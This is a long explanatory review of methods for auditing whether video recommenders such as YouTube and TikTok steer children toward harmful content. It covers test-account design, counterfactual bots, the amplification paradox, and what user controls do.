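What a child watches affects what the recommender offers next, and random clicking in a blank browser misses that effect. Researchers study it with test accounts, which imitate a viewer by following rules about what to watch, like, follow or skip. The results depend heavily on those rules. An account that watches every gun video it is shown will soon be shown more of them, and readers could easily mistake this for proof that the platform leads children to guns.

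### Choices in setting up an account

The tester first declares an age, which determines the protections the platform applies. Children often give a false age. Between 2019 and 2023, Meta received 1.1 million reports of Instagram accounts belonging to children under 13, according to *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025). A thorough test would therefore simulate the same child twice, once with the child's true age and once with an adult's.

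The settings that come with an account's stated age also matter. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025) compared accounts set to ages 13 and 18 on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. YouTube asked for parental supervision of the younger accounts, and the researchers chose the least restrictive setting. Their YouTube results for those accounts therefore apply to a child whose parent has left most of the filtering off.

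The next step is to choose the creators each account starts with. The Tech Transparency Project's *YouTube Leads Young Gamers to Videos of Guns, School Shootings*, a 2023 report from an American watchdog group, describes four accounts that each began with at least 100 gaming videos. Zhou and colleagues gave some of their Chinese accounts a milder start, in which they liked 10 to 20 common videos, on subjects such as campus life, and followed 30 to 50 typical creators, such as people who give study tips. These accounts most closely match a child who begins with safe creators.

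The hardest choice is how long the accounts should watch each video, because watch time is one of the main things a recommender learns from. Saffari and Pierri's accounts waited only half a second to a second between scrolls, which gave TikTok little evidence of any preference. Eltaher and colleagues' accounts watched each English video for about 20 seconds and skipped all others. Even watching every video for the same time is not perfectly neutral, because 20 seconds is enough to finish a short clip but not a long one, and a platform may treat finishing as a sign of interest.

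| Audit | Platform | Accounts | Behaviour | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project | YouTube | 4 | Watched gaming videos; half then watched recommendations | 30 days |
| Eltaher and colleagues | YouTube, TikTok, Instagram | 10 set-ups | Scrolled; some also searched | About two hours |
| Xue and colleagues | TikTok | 20 | Scrolled; two also searched | 4 days |
| Zhou and colleagues | Douyin, Kwai | 12 | Scrolled; most first followed ordinary creators | 6 months |
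| Saffari and Pierri | TikTok | 36 | Scrolled, searched, scrolled again | 5 days per phase |
| Escher and colleagues | YouTube | 180 single-use profiles | Watched ten videos, then took eight random steps | One session |

Finally, the tester needs control accounts that differ from the others in only one respect. Without them, nobody can tell whether a feed changed because of what the account did or because the platform changed for everyone.

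### Four young gamers

Two of the Tech Transparency Project's accounts had a declared age of nine and two had a declared age of 14, and all four were male. On each account, an adult researcher played every video in a list of gaming videos to the end three times and liked it. The list for the nine-year-old accounts included Roblox and Lego Star Wars, along with a horror game. The list for the 14-year-old accounts was mainly shooting games. From 1 to 30 November 2022, researchers recorded the recommendations on each account's homepage. In each age group, they used one account to watch 50 of the recommended videos and watched none on the other.

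| Declared age | Real-firearms videos offered to the account that watched none | Offered to the account that watched 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 34 | 382 |
| 14 | 172 | 1,325 |

These figures count every recommendation, including repeats of the same video. YouTube recommended one video 22 times to the test account that posed as a 14-year-old and watched recommended videos. The category includes product reviews and shooting demonstrations, which not every researcher would call harmful, but the group judged that many of the videos it recorded broke YouTube's rules. YouTube later removed at least one of them. Google had told the US Supreme Court that since 2019 YouTube's recommendations had not shown even borderline videos.

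YouTube objected that the report gave no totals. The group says only that each account received "thousands" of recommendations, so nobody can work out what share were about guns. The missing totals matter less when comparing accounts. For the two accounts posing as nine-year-olds to have had the same share, the one that watched recommended videos would have had to receive 11 times as many recommendations in total as the other. For the two posing as 14-year-olds, it would have had to receive nearly eight times as many.

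A more serious gap is that the report doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 50 videos, which it describes only as "a selection". If they mostly chose gun videos, they showed that YouTube offers more of what a viewer watches. The finding is much more worrying if they chose the videos without regard to guns.

The accounts that watched no recommendations are better evidence about an ordinary young gamer. The nine-year-old's account received about one gun video a day and the 14-year-old's nearly six, though both had watched only gaming videos. But no account watched a different subject, such as football, for comparison, so the test can't show that an interest in games led to the gun videos.

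### Identical accounts, different feeds

Each of those comparisons also involves only two accounts, and accounts that behave identically can receive very different feeds. Xue and colleagues ran ten TikTok accounts with a declared age of 13 in Italy, each scrolling through 88 videos a day for four days. Their software labelled 2.3% of the videos harmful on the median account, fewer than 10% on most accounts, and about 14% and 25% on two others.

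At 352 videos per account, 2.3% is eight videos and 25% is 88. A gap that large can't come from chance in which videos appeared, so the two feeds must have differed, at least in the video descriptions, which were all the software read. Comparing only those two accounts would have shown an 11-fold difference, the same as between the two nine-year-old gamers, even though Xue and colleagues' accounts had followed the same instructions. A tester who picked two of the ten accounts at random would have a 36% chance of getting exactly one outlier.

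In both age groups of the gaming test, the account that watched recommended videos received more gun videos than the account that didn't. If watching had no effect, this would still happen by chance one time in four. Watching probably did have an effect, since recommenders are built to respond to viewing, but four accounts are too few to estimate its size.

### Accounts that mostly scroll

For accounts that only scrolled, Eltaher and colleagues judged 15% of the YouTube videos shown to 13-year-old accounts harmful, compared with 8.17% for 18-year-old accounts. On TikTok the figures were 7.83% and 5.67%. Most of the harm was low severity, a category that included comedians joking about sensitive subjects.

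Other audits did not find that younger accounts fared worse. Xue and colleagues' adult accounts had a median of 3.4%, slightly above the teenagers'. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent difference between declared ages of 13, 15 and 17. However, the youngest profiles actually gave their age as 14, because the Chinese platforms require identity checks for anyone younger. A declared age seems to be a weak and unpredictable signal, at least outside children's modes. In Youth Mode, the restricted setting on Douyin and Kwai, Zhou and colleagues found no harmful videos among 8,551.

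Eltaher and colleagues also timed how long each account took to reach its first harmful video. For the 13-year-olds who only scrolled, the average was 3 minutes 6 seconds on YouTube and 3 minutes 49 seconds on TikTok. These short times indicate exposure to harmful videos but don't show whether the feed drifted towards them, because a feed that never changes would produce similar times. If a constant share p of videos is harmful, the first one arrives after an average of 1/p videos. At 20 seconds a video, that is 2 minutes 13 seconds for a share of 15% and 4 minutes 15 seconds for 7.83%.

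Eltaher and colleagues' data may contain weak evidence of real drift, however. Some of the YouTube accounts set to age 13 scrolled through 100 videos before searching, as the scrolling-only accounts did, and about 7% of those videos were harmful. The scrolling-only accounts averaged 15% over 300 videos. If they also began at 7%, about 19% of their remaining 200 videos were harmful. But they may have had worse feeds from the start, as two of Xue and colleagues' accounts apparently did. Eltaher and colleagues broke down the results by round only for the accounts that searched, so it is unclear which happened.

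On the accounts that ran searches, the share of harmful videos rose from 7% to 10.5% by the last round, which followed a search for riskier terms. The published percentages are consistent with about 200 videos per round, which would mean an increase from 14 harmful videos to 21. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five.

### Six months on Douyin and Kwai

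Zhou and colleagues collected 186,727 videos between July and December 2025. Their classifier flagged 10,268 of the 168,165 videos from standard feeds as harmful, which gives their headline figure of 6.11%. More than half of the flagged videos were sexualised images of minors.

The 6.11% averages the months before and after the Chinese government's crackdown in September, so it is too low for the summer and too high for the winter. The researchers had no unaffected accounts for comparison, but the harmful share fell so sharply on both of the accounts they tracked throughout that the crackdown is very likely the cause. The harmful share also depended on the platform. Of the videos shown to identical accounts with no history, 3.70% were harmful on Kwai and 2.65% on Douyin.

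One of the two tracked accounts had followed ordinary creators and the other had no history.

| Month in 2025 | No history | Followed ordinary creators |
|---|---|---|
| July | 14.64% | 12.92% |
| October | 2.90% | 3.14% |
| December | 3.13% | 3.90% |

Following ordinary creators neither protected the account nor made its feed much worse. The period from October to December comes closest in these audits to testing drift over months, because both accounts scrolled without liking or commenting. The share of videos flagged as harmful rose for both accounts, but the increases were small enough that they could be due to chance. Because there was only one account of each kind, and the classifier raises many false alarms when harmful videos are rare, the result can rule out only a dramatic rise.

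### Accounts that act on an interest

The most alarming results come from accounts that did something to attract harmful material. On 6 December, one of Zhou and colleagues' accounts opened the comments under more than 50 harmful videos, without liking or writing anything. Harmful videos made up 32.16% of its feed that day and 50.68% the next. That share stayed above 41% until 10 December and then fell to 12–13%.

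Zhou and colleagues attribute this to passive browsing, but the account had to open dozens of harmful videos to read the comments, which is a strong signal of interest. The test used only one account and had no control. The account's baseline of 4.01% was measured in October, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 32.16% happened before the browsing. The fall afterwards suggests that an interest's effect on the feed partly fades within a week if the account stops showing that interest.

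Saffari and Pierri's accounts searched for harmful subjects, and their feeds barely changed afterwards. The two results are compatible if opening videos affects recommendations more than searching does, though differences between the apps might also explain the different results.

Campaigners have used similar methods. *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, by the Center for Countering Digital Harm (formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate), summarises the group's 2026 investigation, *The Looks Trap*. The group's researchers posed as 13-year-old boys on TikTok. One account received harmful material about changing one's looks within eight minutes, and another received suicide or self-harm content within five. By the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's rules.

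After the researchers "simulated worsening body anxiety", the accounts received 19 times as many recommendations about suicide and self-harm. The campaign page doesn't give the underlying counts, so this could mean a rise from one post to 19 or from 50 to 950. It also doesn't give a share for the first hour to compare with the one in four. Most importantly, the accounts changed their behaviour partway through, so the increase could be TikTok's response to the new behaviour.

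The same group tested YouTube with the profile of a 13-year-old British girl who had watched several videos about diets and body image. According to Geekweek Interia's *Badacze alarmują*, a Polish account of a BBC report from 2026, about one in ten of the next 100 "Up Next" videos promoted dangerous eating habits, down from a quarter two years earlier. The group used the same method both times, so the drop is useful evidence that YouTube improved. Britain's Online Safety Act began requiring stronger protection for children in July 2025, but tests in the United States and the European Union gave similar results, so the British law may not be the only cause. Since the girl's profile began with diet videos, the test measures how readily YouTube continues a theme. YouTube might never recommend any of these videos to a child who had watched only cartoons.

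### Measuring how far a feed bends

In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this kind of response directly. Their software reads a TikTok video's description and transcribed speech, scores how well the video fits a chosen topic and mood, and then chooses an action. They designed it to learn by trial and error which actions steer the feed fastest. But that would have taken thousands of videos per topic, and TikTok's checks for automated accounts interfered, so they used a simpler rule.

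The software liked a video if the score passed a threshold and skipped it otherwise. It continued for at least 100 videos and until it had liked four of the last ten, then scrolled through 50 more without liking any. A control account only scrolled.

| Target | On-target videos compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Sports | 2 times as many |
| Pets | 3 times as many |
| Sad videos on any topic | No clear difference |
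| Sad videos about mental health | 2 times, rising to 3 times |

The figures for sports and pets date from about the 100th video, and the feeds kept up those rates after the liking stopped. Pets are the most useful comparison, because liking pet videos tripled their number and liking sad mental health videos eventually tripled the number of those. TikTok seems to have treated a troubling subject much like a harmless one, rather than favoring it. A regulator might well still object, since a platform could choose to respond less strongly to signs of distress. Each target had only one account, so the multiples are rough.

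### Why responsiveness is not drift

A feed that gets worse when an account acts anxious or interested is responsive, but a child who never sends those signals might see no drift at all. A simple model shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the harmful share of tomorrow's feed is

b + g × e

where b is the share that the feed would contain anyway, e is the harmful share of the videos that the account watches with interest today, and g is the strength of the recommender's response. If the feed's present harmful share is h, the earlier formula for a child who is w times as likely to pick a harmful video as a harmless one gives

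e = w × h / (w × h + 1 − h)

In this invented case, b is 1% and g is 0.5. Every row uses the same recommender, and only the account's behaviour differs.

| The account takes an interest in | Long-run harmful share |
|---|---|
| All videos equally (w = 1) | 2% |
| Harmful videos 1.5 times as readily | 4% |
| Harmful videos 3 times as readily | 28% |
| Harmful videos only | 51% |

A tester who used only the last rule would report that the harmful share of the feed rose from 1% to 51%, while one who used only the first would report a rise from 1% to 2%. Both reports would be accurate for the accounts tested, but neither would apply to a moderately curious child.

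The jump between the second and third rows comes from feedback. While harmful videos are rare, each day's harmful share is roughly g × w times the previous day's, plus b. If g × w is below 1, the share soon levels off, but above 1 it keeps growing until harmful videos are common enough to compete with each other for the child's attention. A small difference in taste can therefore give one child a nearly harmless feed and another a bad one.

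Real recommenders are far more complicated, but audits of them have the same problem. Eltaher and colleagues describe an Amnesty International test with 40 TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-olds. Within five to six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to the accounts that expressed an interest in mental health were potentially harmful. That is a serious finding about teenagers who are already struggling. Applying it to other teenagers would require knowing how often they send the same signals, which test accounts can't measure.

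### A closer model from Kyrgyzstan

The best existing template for a test of drift is the study by Escher and colleagues of whether YouTube steers Kyrgyz children towards the Russian language. Before each random walk, their software played ten videos in random order, for about five minutes each. During the walk, it recorded six recommendations at each step. It used each browser profile only once, so nothing carried over between runs. It did not declare an age, because earlier audits had found that an account's age setting did not significantly affect YouTube's recommendations.

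The researchers compared four imaginary viewers, with 41 to 47 runs for each.

| Viewing history | Recommendations over the eight steps |
|---|---|
| Russian children's videos | Mostly Russian throughout |
| Russian adults' videos | Mostly Russian throughout |
| Kyrgyz adults' videos | Mostly Kyrgyz throughout |
| Kyrgyz children's videos | Kyrgyz led at first, then fell behind English and wordless videos |

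The adult profiles also clicked at random but kept their preference for Kyrgyz, so random clicking alone does not explain why the child profiles lost theirs. Something about Kyrgyz children's videos made the difference, perhaps that YouTube links them to cartoons from other countries. By the end, the child profiles were seeing fewer Kyrgyz videos than brand-new visitors see on the homepage.

The parents were right that the feed moved away from Kyrgyz, but in these runs it moved mainly towards English and wordless videos. The search results were closer to the shift towards Russian that they feared. Even with equal numbers of Kyrgyz and Russian search terms, searches for children's interests returned more Russian results and far fewer Kyrgyz ones than searches for adults' interests. A study of harm should likewise record what a feed moves towards as well as what it moves away from, since the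 videos that replace nursery songs may be harmless.

This method would be harder to apply to harmful videos, because harm is disputed and rare, whereas language is simple to label and each of the main languages was common. The published statistical model also treats recommendations from the same run as independent, a weakness it shares with Radesky and colleagues' trend tests, although more than 40 runs per viewer is far better than one or two.

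### A better test

A convincing audit of drift would start many accounts on the same day with the same safe creators and randomly assign each account to one of several rules.

| Group | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Watch every recommended video in the same way | Tests for drift without any special interest |
| Harmless interest | Linger on a harmless subject, such as pets | Measures ordinary responsiveness |
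| Curious | Linger somewhat longer on harmful videos | Tests whether mild curiosity snowballs |
| Fresh | Open a new account each day and only scroll | Tracks changes that affect everyone |

The rules for how the accounts behave must stay fixed throughout the test. If the curious accounts linger twice as long on harmful videos in the first week, they should do the same in the fourth. They will still send more signals of interest if the feed offers more harmful videos, but that feedback loop is part of what the test measures. Software should apply the rules, because a person choosing videos may unconsciously pick the striking ones.

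The fresh accounts would reveal a change like the Chinese crackdown, which would lower the harmful share in every group at once.

Before starting, the researchers should publish their definition of harm, the length of the test and a single main measure of drift. A simple measure is the harmful share in an account's last week minus the share in its second week. This leaves out the first week, when the feed is still adjusting to a new account. Each account then contributes one number, however many videos it watched. The test would show drift if the neutral group's average were above zero and above any change among the fresh accounts over the same dates.

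The uncertainty is much greater when the unit of analysis is the account rather than the video. Suppose eight of Xue and colleagues' ten teenage accounts were at the median of 2.3% and the other two were at 14% and 25%. The average would be 5.7%. If all 3,520 videos counted as independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 5.0% to 6.5%. With the ten accounts as the units, it would be about 0.2% to 11.3%, which is about seven times as wide.

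Saffari and Pierri checked for this problem by resampling whole accounts first and then videos, and most of their intervals hardly changed. That is reassuring about their search results, which differed by only a few percentage points between accounts in the same group. But each group had three accounts, too few to estimate how often a feed like Xue and colleagues' 25% outlier occurs.

The number of accounts needed in each group is roughly

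n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the main measure between accounts, δ is the smallest difference between two groups that the researchers want to detect, and 15.7 gives an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for significance. In the Xue example, σ is 7.7 percentage points. If changes over time vary as much as those levels do, detecting a difference of five points takes about 38 accounts per group, and a difference of three points takes just over 100. None of the audits of harmful videos described here came close to that.

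Running hundreds of accounts is difficult because platforms look for automated viewers and may show them different videos. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their accounts' limited histories could have made them easier to detect. Le and colleagues used each new TikTok account by hand for two to four days, until the app showed it advertisements. They took this as a sign that the account had passed as a real user's. A large audit would need similar preparation in every group, including a stock of prepared accounts for the fresh group, so that any effect of detection is similar across groups.

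## Separating the recommender's effect from the viewer's choices

A test account follows rules based on a researcher's guess about how a viewer behaves. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues instead used records of what real people watched. They copied one person's viewing into several accounts, then had one account continue with the videos that person went on to watch while the others followed YouTube's recommendations. The viewers were American adults and the subject was politics, as in most research of this kind, so the method is more useful for a study of children than the results are.

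### Counterfactual bots

The method has five steps.

1. Obtain real histories. The Nielsen Company, which measures media audiences, had recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers cut stretches of 120 consecutive YouTube videos from the records of the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140.
2. Choose viewers of different types. Of the 125 histories selected, 32 were almost entirely centrist and 93 contained a low, medium or high amount of far-right material.
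3. Give four accounts the same past. Four automated accounts, or bots, watched the first 60 videos of a history in the same order. They spent half as long on each video as the person had, up to ten minutes.
4. Separate them for the next 60 videos. The control bot continued with the person's real history. Another bot always opened the top suggestion beside the video, a third picked at random from the top 30 suggestions there, and a fourth picked at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.
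5. Score the videos that each bot watched and compare the scores. The researchers ran each history between two and three times on average, because YouTube can give different recommendations to accounts with identical pasts.

They then calculated

preference = y_control − y_algorithm

where each y is the average partisan score of the videos that a bot watched. A positive result means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender alone would have supplied. On this scale the average video scores zero, the standard deviation is 0.08, and a video counts as far-right above 0.16.

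| Rule the bot followed | Baseline gap | Added for each far-right video in the first 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Top suggestion beside the video | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| Random suggestion beside the video | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Random homepage video | 0.047 | 0.002 |

The gap was positive under all three rules and widest for the people who watched the most far-right material. For them, blindly following YouTube's recommendations led to much milder viewing than their own choices did. Far-left viewers showed the same pattern. The gap stayed the same over the 60 videos, so there was no sign that following recommendations led to steadily more extreme videos.

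The 32 centrist viewers are the closest match to a child who begins with safe creators. All four of their bots watched mostly non-partisan videos, with only small differences between them, which is mild evidence against drift. The study's main conclusion, that recommendations moderate what people watch, is based mainly on people who already watched far-right channels, so it is weak evidence about how anyone starts watching them.

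The control bot also doesn't show what a person would watch without a recommender. Real viewers chose from what YouTube showed them, so the "preference" in the formula includes every recommendation they accepted. The method compares following recommendations blindly with following them selectively while also using searches, subscriptions and links.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also examined people who had watched several far-right videos in quick succession just before the bots separated. Such bursts predict more far-right viewing later, which could mean the recommender responds too strongly to them. But after bursts of three or four videos, the real viewers went on to watch more partisan material than the bots that followed recommendations. The researchers concluded that a burst signals a change in the viewer's tastes, though their design can't show what caused the change.

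### Simulated viewers who always follow

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test, which used 100,000 simulated viewers instead of real histories. The researchers trained each viewer on 100 videos of one political leaning, and the leanings ranged from very left to very right. Each viewer then opened one of its training videos and followed the top suggestion 20 times, as autoplay would. The researchers scored each video's slant from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), based on the politics of the Twitter users who had posted about it.

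| Measure | Early in the trail | Later in the trail |
|---|---|---|
| Mean slant, very left viewers | −0.75 | −0.79 |
| Mean slant, very right viewers | +0.77 | +0.79 |
| Recommendations from "problematic" channels | 1.2% (step 1) | 2.5% (step 10) |

The changes in slant are tiny, but this measure averages only the videos that match the viewer's own leaning. If a centrist viewer's trail jumped to the far right, the far-right video would drop out of the centrist average. So the measure can detect very right viewers moving further right, but not a moderate viewer leaving the centre.

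The count of problematic channels is better suited to that question. Haroon and colleagues used lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. None of these channels appeared in the training, so each recommendation of one introduced something new. Over the whole trail, 36.1% of the simulated viewers were recommended at least one of these channels. The share ranged from 32% of left and centrist viewers to 40% of very right ones. The published counts add up to about 90,000 recommendations, or roughly two and a half for each viewer who received any.

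The share rose from 1.2% to 2.5% over ten steps, which is a small drift. But the lists include socialist and religious conservative channels that many people would not call harmful. The share began to fall after step 10. The researchers suspect that the lists were missing channels deeper in the trail, so the fall may not be real.

*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the paper, reported that recommendations led users to "increasingly radical content". The published version reports no meaningful increase in ideological extremity, but a growing share of problematic channels. Both versions describe the same 100,000 simulated viewers. A reader who saw only one of these two measures would get a different impression of YouTube depending on which one it was.

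### The amplification paradox

Simulated viewers who follow recommendations often end up with more extreme material, but real viewers' records show little sign of this. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call this the amplification paradox. They attribute it to real people declining most of the extreme videos they are offered, and the recommender learning from those choices.

An invented example shows why both parts of the explanation matter. Suppose 10% of the videos in a catalogue are niche, and a viewer is a tenth as likely to pick any given niche video as any given ordinary one. The viewer would pick niche videos 1.1% of the time when choosing from the whole catalogue.

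| Niche share of recommendations | Random clicker picks niche | Viewer with ordinary tastes picks niche |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.5% |

When a recommender raises the niche share of its suggestions to 15%, a random clicker sees a good deal of niche content, while the ordinary viewer's niche share is only 1.7%. That is still more than the 1.1% they would watch without a recommender, so declining videos doesn't by itself cancel the amplification. The recommender also has to adapt to the viewer's choices. If it cuts niche videos to 5% of its suggestions because the viewer ignores them, the viewer watches fewer than they would without a recommender.

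Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a recommender that had no information about politics. Extreme items behaved as they did only because few people wanted them, and the researchers expect the same of harmless minority interests such as Japanese carpentry. They call their model something like an "existence proof". It shows that the explanation is possible but does not establish that YouTube works this way. The model also fixes everyone's tastes in advance, and the researchers leave recommenders that shape tastes to later work.

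Haroon and colleagues largely accepted the criticism. Citing the paradox paper, they acknowledged that they had no data on what real users click and that future audits should include it. The counterfactual bots, which two of the paradox paper's three authors helped develop, followed recommendations as blindly as any simulated viewer, yet their viewing didn't grow more extreme. Their training may explain why. Hosseinmardi and colleagues object that some earlier audits assumed far more concentrated extreme viewing than any real person does, and that objection could apply to a simulated viewer that has watched 100 videos of one leaning. If they are right, part of the paradox comes from how researchers trained the accounts rather than from how people choose.

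### Do children decline what they are offered?

The paradox disappears if the viewer accepts whatever plays next, and small children may come close to doing so. Researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere built a tablet app in which preschoolers planned a playlist of YouTube videos. Alexis Hiniker, who worked on the study, describes it in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Research Suggests Well-Designed Preschool Apps Can Encourage Family Engagement and Self-Regulation* (2018). When the playlist ended, the children regularly put the tablet away themselves, although they knew they could watch more. When new videos started automatically, they kept watching, and parents had to step in more often. The study did not test whether the children would have kept watching a frightening video.

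Adults also go along with autoplay, but less completely. *Does autoplay distort what we watch online?* (2023), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports a test of 2,800 adults on a mock video platform that put warnings before potentially harmful clips. Just under a quarter skipped the clips when they had to choose, and 16% did when the clips would start automatically after five seconds. Half of those who watched under autoplay had clicked to start them. A four-year-old can't read a warning, so the adult figures probably understate how much autoplay determines what a child that young watches.

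Older children choose more for themselves. ACTC (2024), an Australian study of children's streaming, found that 51.4% of children streaming alone searched for a particular title, while 48.6% scrolled through the service's recommendations. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 37 children, and the study covered streaming services in general as well as YouTube.

The second half of the paradox, in which the recommender learns that viewers don't want the extreme videos, is also less certain to hold for children. It depends on viewers recognising such videos and skipping them. A toddler might pick an Elsagate imitation as readily as the original cartoon, and the recommender would get no signal that the video was unwanted unless the child stopped watching.

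The finding that recommendations moderate what adults watch should therefore not be applied to toddlers. A bot that always opens the top suggestion is a fairly realistic model of a toddler on autoplay, so the videos it encounters are close to those the child would see. The adult pattern is more plausible for a ten-year-old who searches, subscribes and swaps links with friends, but testing whether it holds requires the child's real viewing history.

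### An invented example: a ten-year-old's history

Suppose a family gives researchers a list of the last 120 videos their ten-year-old daughter watched. The first 60 are drawing lessons, football and building games from safe creators, and none is harmful. Of the next 60, six are harmful under the study's rule for her age.

The researchers set up the control bot, a second bot that follows the top suggestion and a third that picks from the homepage. They add a fourth, which the adult study didn't have, that watches only new videos from channels the girl already followed at video 60. They run each bot ten times, and the table gives the average share of watched videos that were harmful.

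| Rule | Videos 61–80 | 81–100 | 101–120 | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her real choices | 5% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Top suggestion | 2% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Random homepage video | 3% | 6% | 9% | 6% |
| Channels she already followed | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The formula gives a preference of 10 − 3 = 7 percentage points relative to the top suggestion and 4 points relative to the homepage. On this reading, the girl drifted mainly through her own choices, and she would have watched milder videos if she had followed YouTube's recommendations.

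The same numbers look worse for YouTube when compared with the channels she already followed. The top suggestion adds one point in the first 20 videos, two in the next and three in the last, and the homepage adds two, five and eight. These effects grow with each block, as they would if the recommender were causing drift. The two readings are consistent because the recommender made things worse than a feed of familiar channels would have, and her actual choices made them worse still.

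"Her choices" may be the wrong name for the remainder. Suppose she found two of the six harmful videos by searching, opened one from a friend's message and tapped the other three on the homepage. The control bot replays all six, so the formula counts them all as her choices. Telling these cases apart would require a record of how she reached each video and what else was on the screen.

For a four-year-old who lets autoplay run, the real history and the top-suggestion bot might both come out at 4%. The preference would be zero because the recommender had chosen nearly everything the child watched, so the result would not rule out an effect of the recommender.

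One history is also weak evidence. Over ten runs, a rise from 2% to 4% in the top-suggestion row means eight harmful videos instead of four, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in ten. The researchers would need many children, each counted as one observation.

### What the method can't show

The method can't detect whether the recommender changed the girl's tastes. Suppose that, during the first 60 videos, the homepage kept offering mild ghost games and she came to like them. When she later searches for horror, the method treats the search as her own preference. All the bots share those 60 videos, so comparing them can't show how the recommender affected her during that time. The control bot can't reveal a change either, because it replays a recording and would watch the same videos whatever YouTube offered.

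Children's viewing histories are hard to collect and replay. They are private, and the families who volunteer them may supervise their children more closely than others do. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had only desktop records, which would miss a child's viewing on a tablet, phone or television. Their bots also replayed several months of viewing in two or three days. The researchers doubt that this changed YouTube's response but couldn't rule it out. In a study of children, bots would be unable to replay any harmful videos that YouTube had since removed, so their histories would contain fewer harmful videos than the children's.

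Some researchers now use AI models to stand in for the viewer. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, a language model ran 1,120 accounts on X. It played 14 invented people, and for each post it chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Accounts for the same person followed the same instructions but could differ in stated age, gender or location. Changing these details made little difference on average, though it shifted some people's feeds one way and others' the opposite way. The same design could give an imaginary ten-year-old two accounts, one stating the child's true age and the other an adult's. But someone would first have to show that a language model picks videos the way a ten-year-old does, and its tastes would still be fixed.

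Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, made their agents more like real viewers by training them on records of how people use short-video apps. The agents' feeds became significantly narrower as they watched. A narrower feed isn't necessarily more harmful, since a child's feed could narrow to only football videos.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt, which took about nine person-months, to repeat earlier test-account studies three years later. The results had changed significantly, and small differences in the simulated user's interests or actions also changed them. The counterfactual bots ran in early 2023, so their results describe YouTube as it was nearly four years ago.

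### The way back

If a child loses interest in harmful videos or a parent intervenes, it matters how long the recommender keeps offering more of them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested how long this lasts, using 44 viewing histories heavy in far-right videos. Their bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from one of these histories, then switched to a centrist viewer's history.

After about 30 centrist videos, the suggestions beside the video looked like those shown to a centrist viewer, however long the bot's far-right history had been. Homepage recommendations also became moderate on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right ones still appeared after 90. These declined more slowly for bots with the longer history.

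In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) tested what a user can do to speed this up. In August 2022, each of their accounts watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics. The topic's share of the homepage rose from 2–11% to 20–37%. Each account then repeated one action 40 times.

| Action | Change in the topic's share of the homepage |
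|---|---|
| Click "Not interested" on a recommendation | −88% |
| Delete watched videos from the history | −77% |
| Click "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Dislike videos already watched | −45% |
| Watch neutral news instead | −38% |
| Open a recommended video and dislike it | −30% |
| Only reload the page | +32% |

Each figure averages four topics, with five accounts and 50 recommendations per topic, so the ranking is more reliable at its ends than in the middle. Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" produced a significant fall in every topic.

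The channel button largely stopped recommendations from blocked channels but did little to reduce those from similar channels. Afterwards, blocked channels made up at most 2% of homepage recommendations, while other channels on the same topic made up 16% to 24%. If a parent blocks one harmful creator, similar creators will probably keep appearing.

None of the actions significantly changed the suggestions beside a video. Liu and colleagues collected these suggestions beside the same on-topic video each time, and YouTube bases them mainly on the video that is playing. That probably also explains why the suggestions recovered so fast for the counterfactual bots, which had switched to different videos. A parent can therefore improve the suggestions beside a video by playing a different one, but has to clean up the homepage separately.

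Children seldom use the "Not interested" button, which works best. Ofcom's *Testing user controls with children* (2025) describes a trial in which 2,403 British children aged 13 to 17 signed up to a mock video platform and watched a short feed. Of these children, 29% clicked the visible dislike button at least once, but only 5% ever clicked "Not interested", which was inside a menu. The eight videos were all harmless, so the children had little reason to object to them.

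When the sign-up screen had "Don't recommend harmful content" already selected, 69% of the children kept it, compared with 51% who picked it when neither option was selected. Younger children will mostly depend on a parent to find the controls, but 44% of American adults who used YouTube didn't know the "Not interested" button existed, according to a survey that Liu and colleagues ran alongside their test.

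## Following what real children watch over time

Test accounts can show how a feed responds to an interest in harmful videos, but not how many children have that interest or how their viewing changes over the following months. Researchers need records of real children's viewing to learn that, and each kind of record is incomplete.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| List from a parent or child | The last few videos watched | Earlier viewing, and how the child reached each video |
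| Donated YouTube history | Videos opened and searches made, with times, sometimes for years | Suggestions the child passed over |
| Donated TikTok history | Every video that played, including those the child swiped away | Viewing from more than a year or two ago |
| Device panel | Addresses of web pages visited, on all sites | Suggestions on those pages, and often viewing in apps |
| Browser plug-in | Pages visited and the suggestions on them | Phones, tablets and televisions |
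| Screen recording | Everything on the screen | Whatever the child doesn't record |
| Platform logs | Videos offered and watched | Viewing elsewhere; outsiders rarely see the logs |

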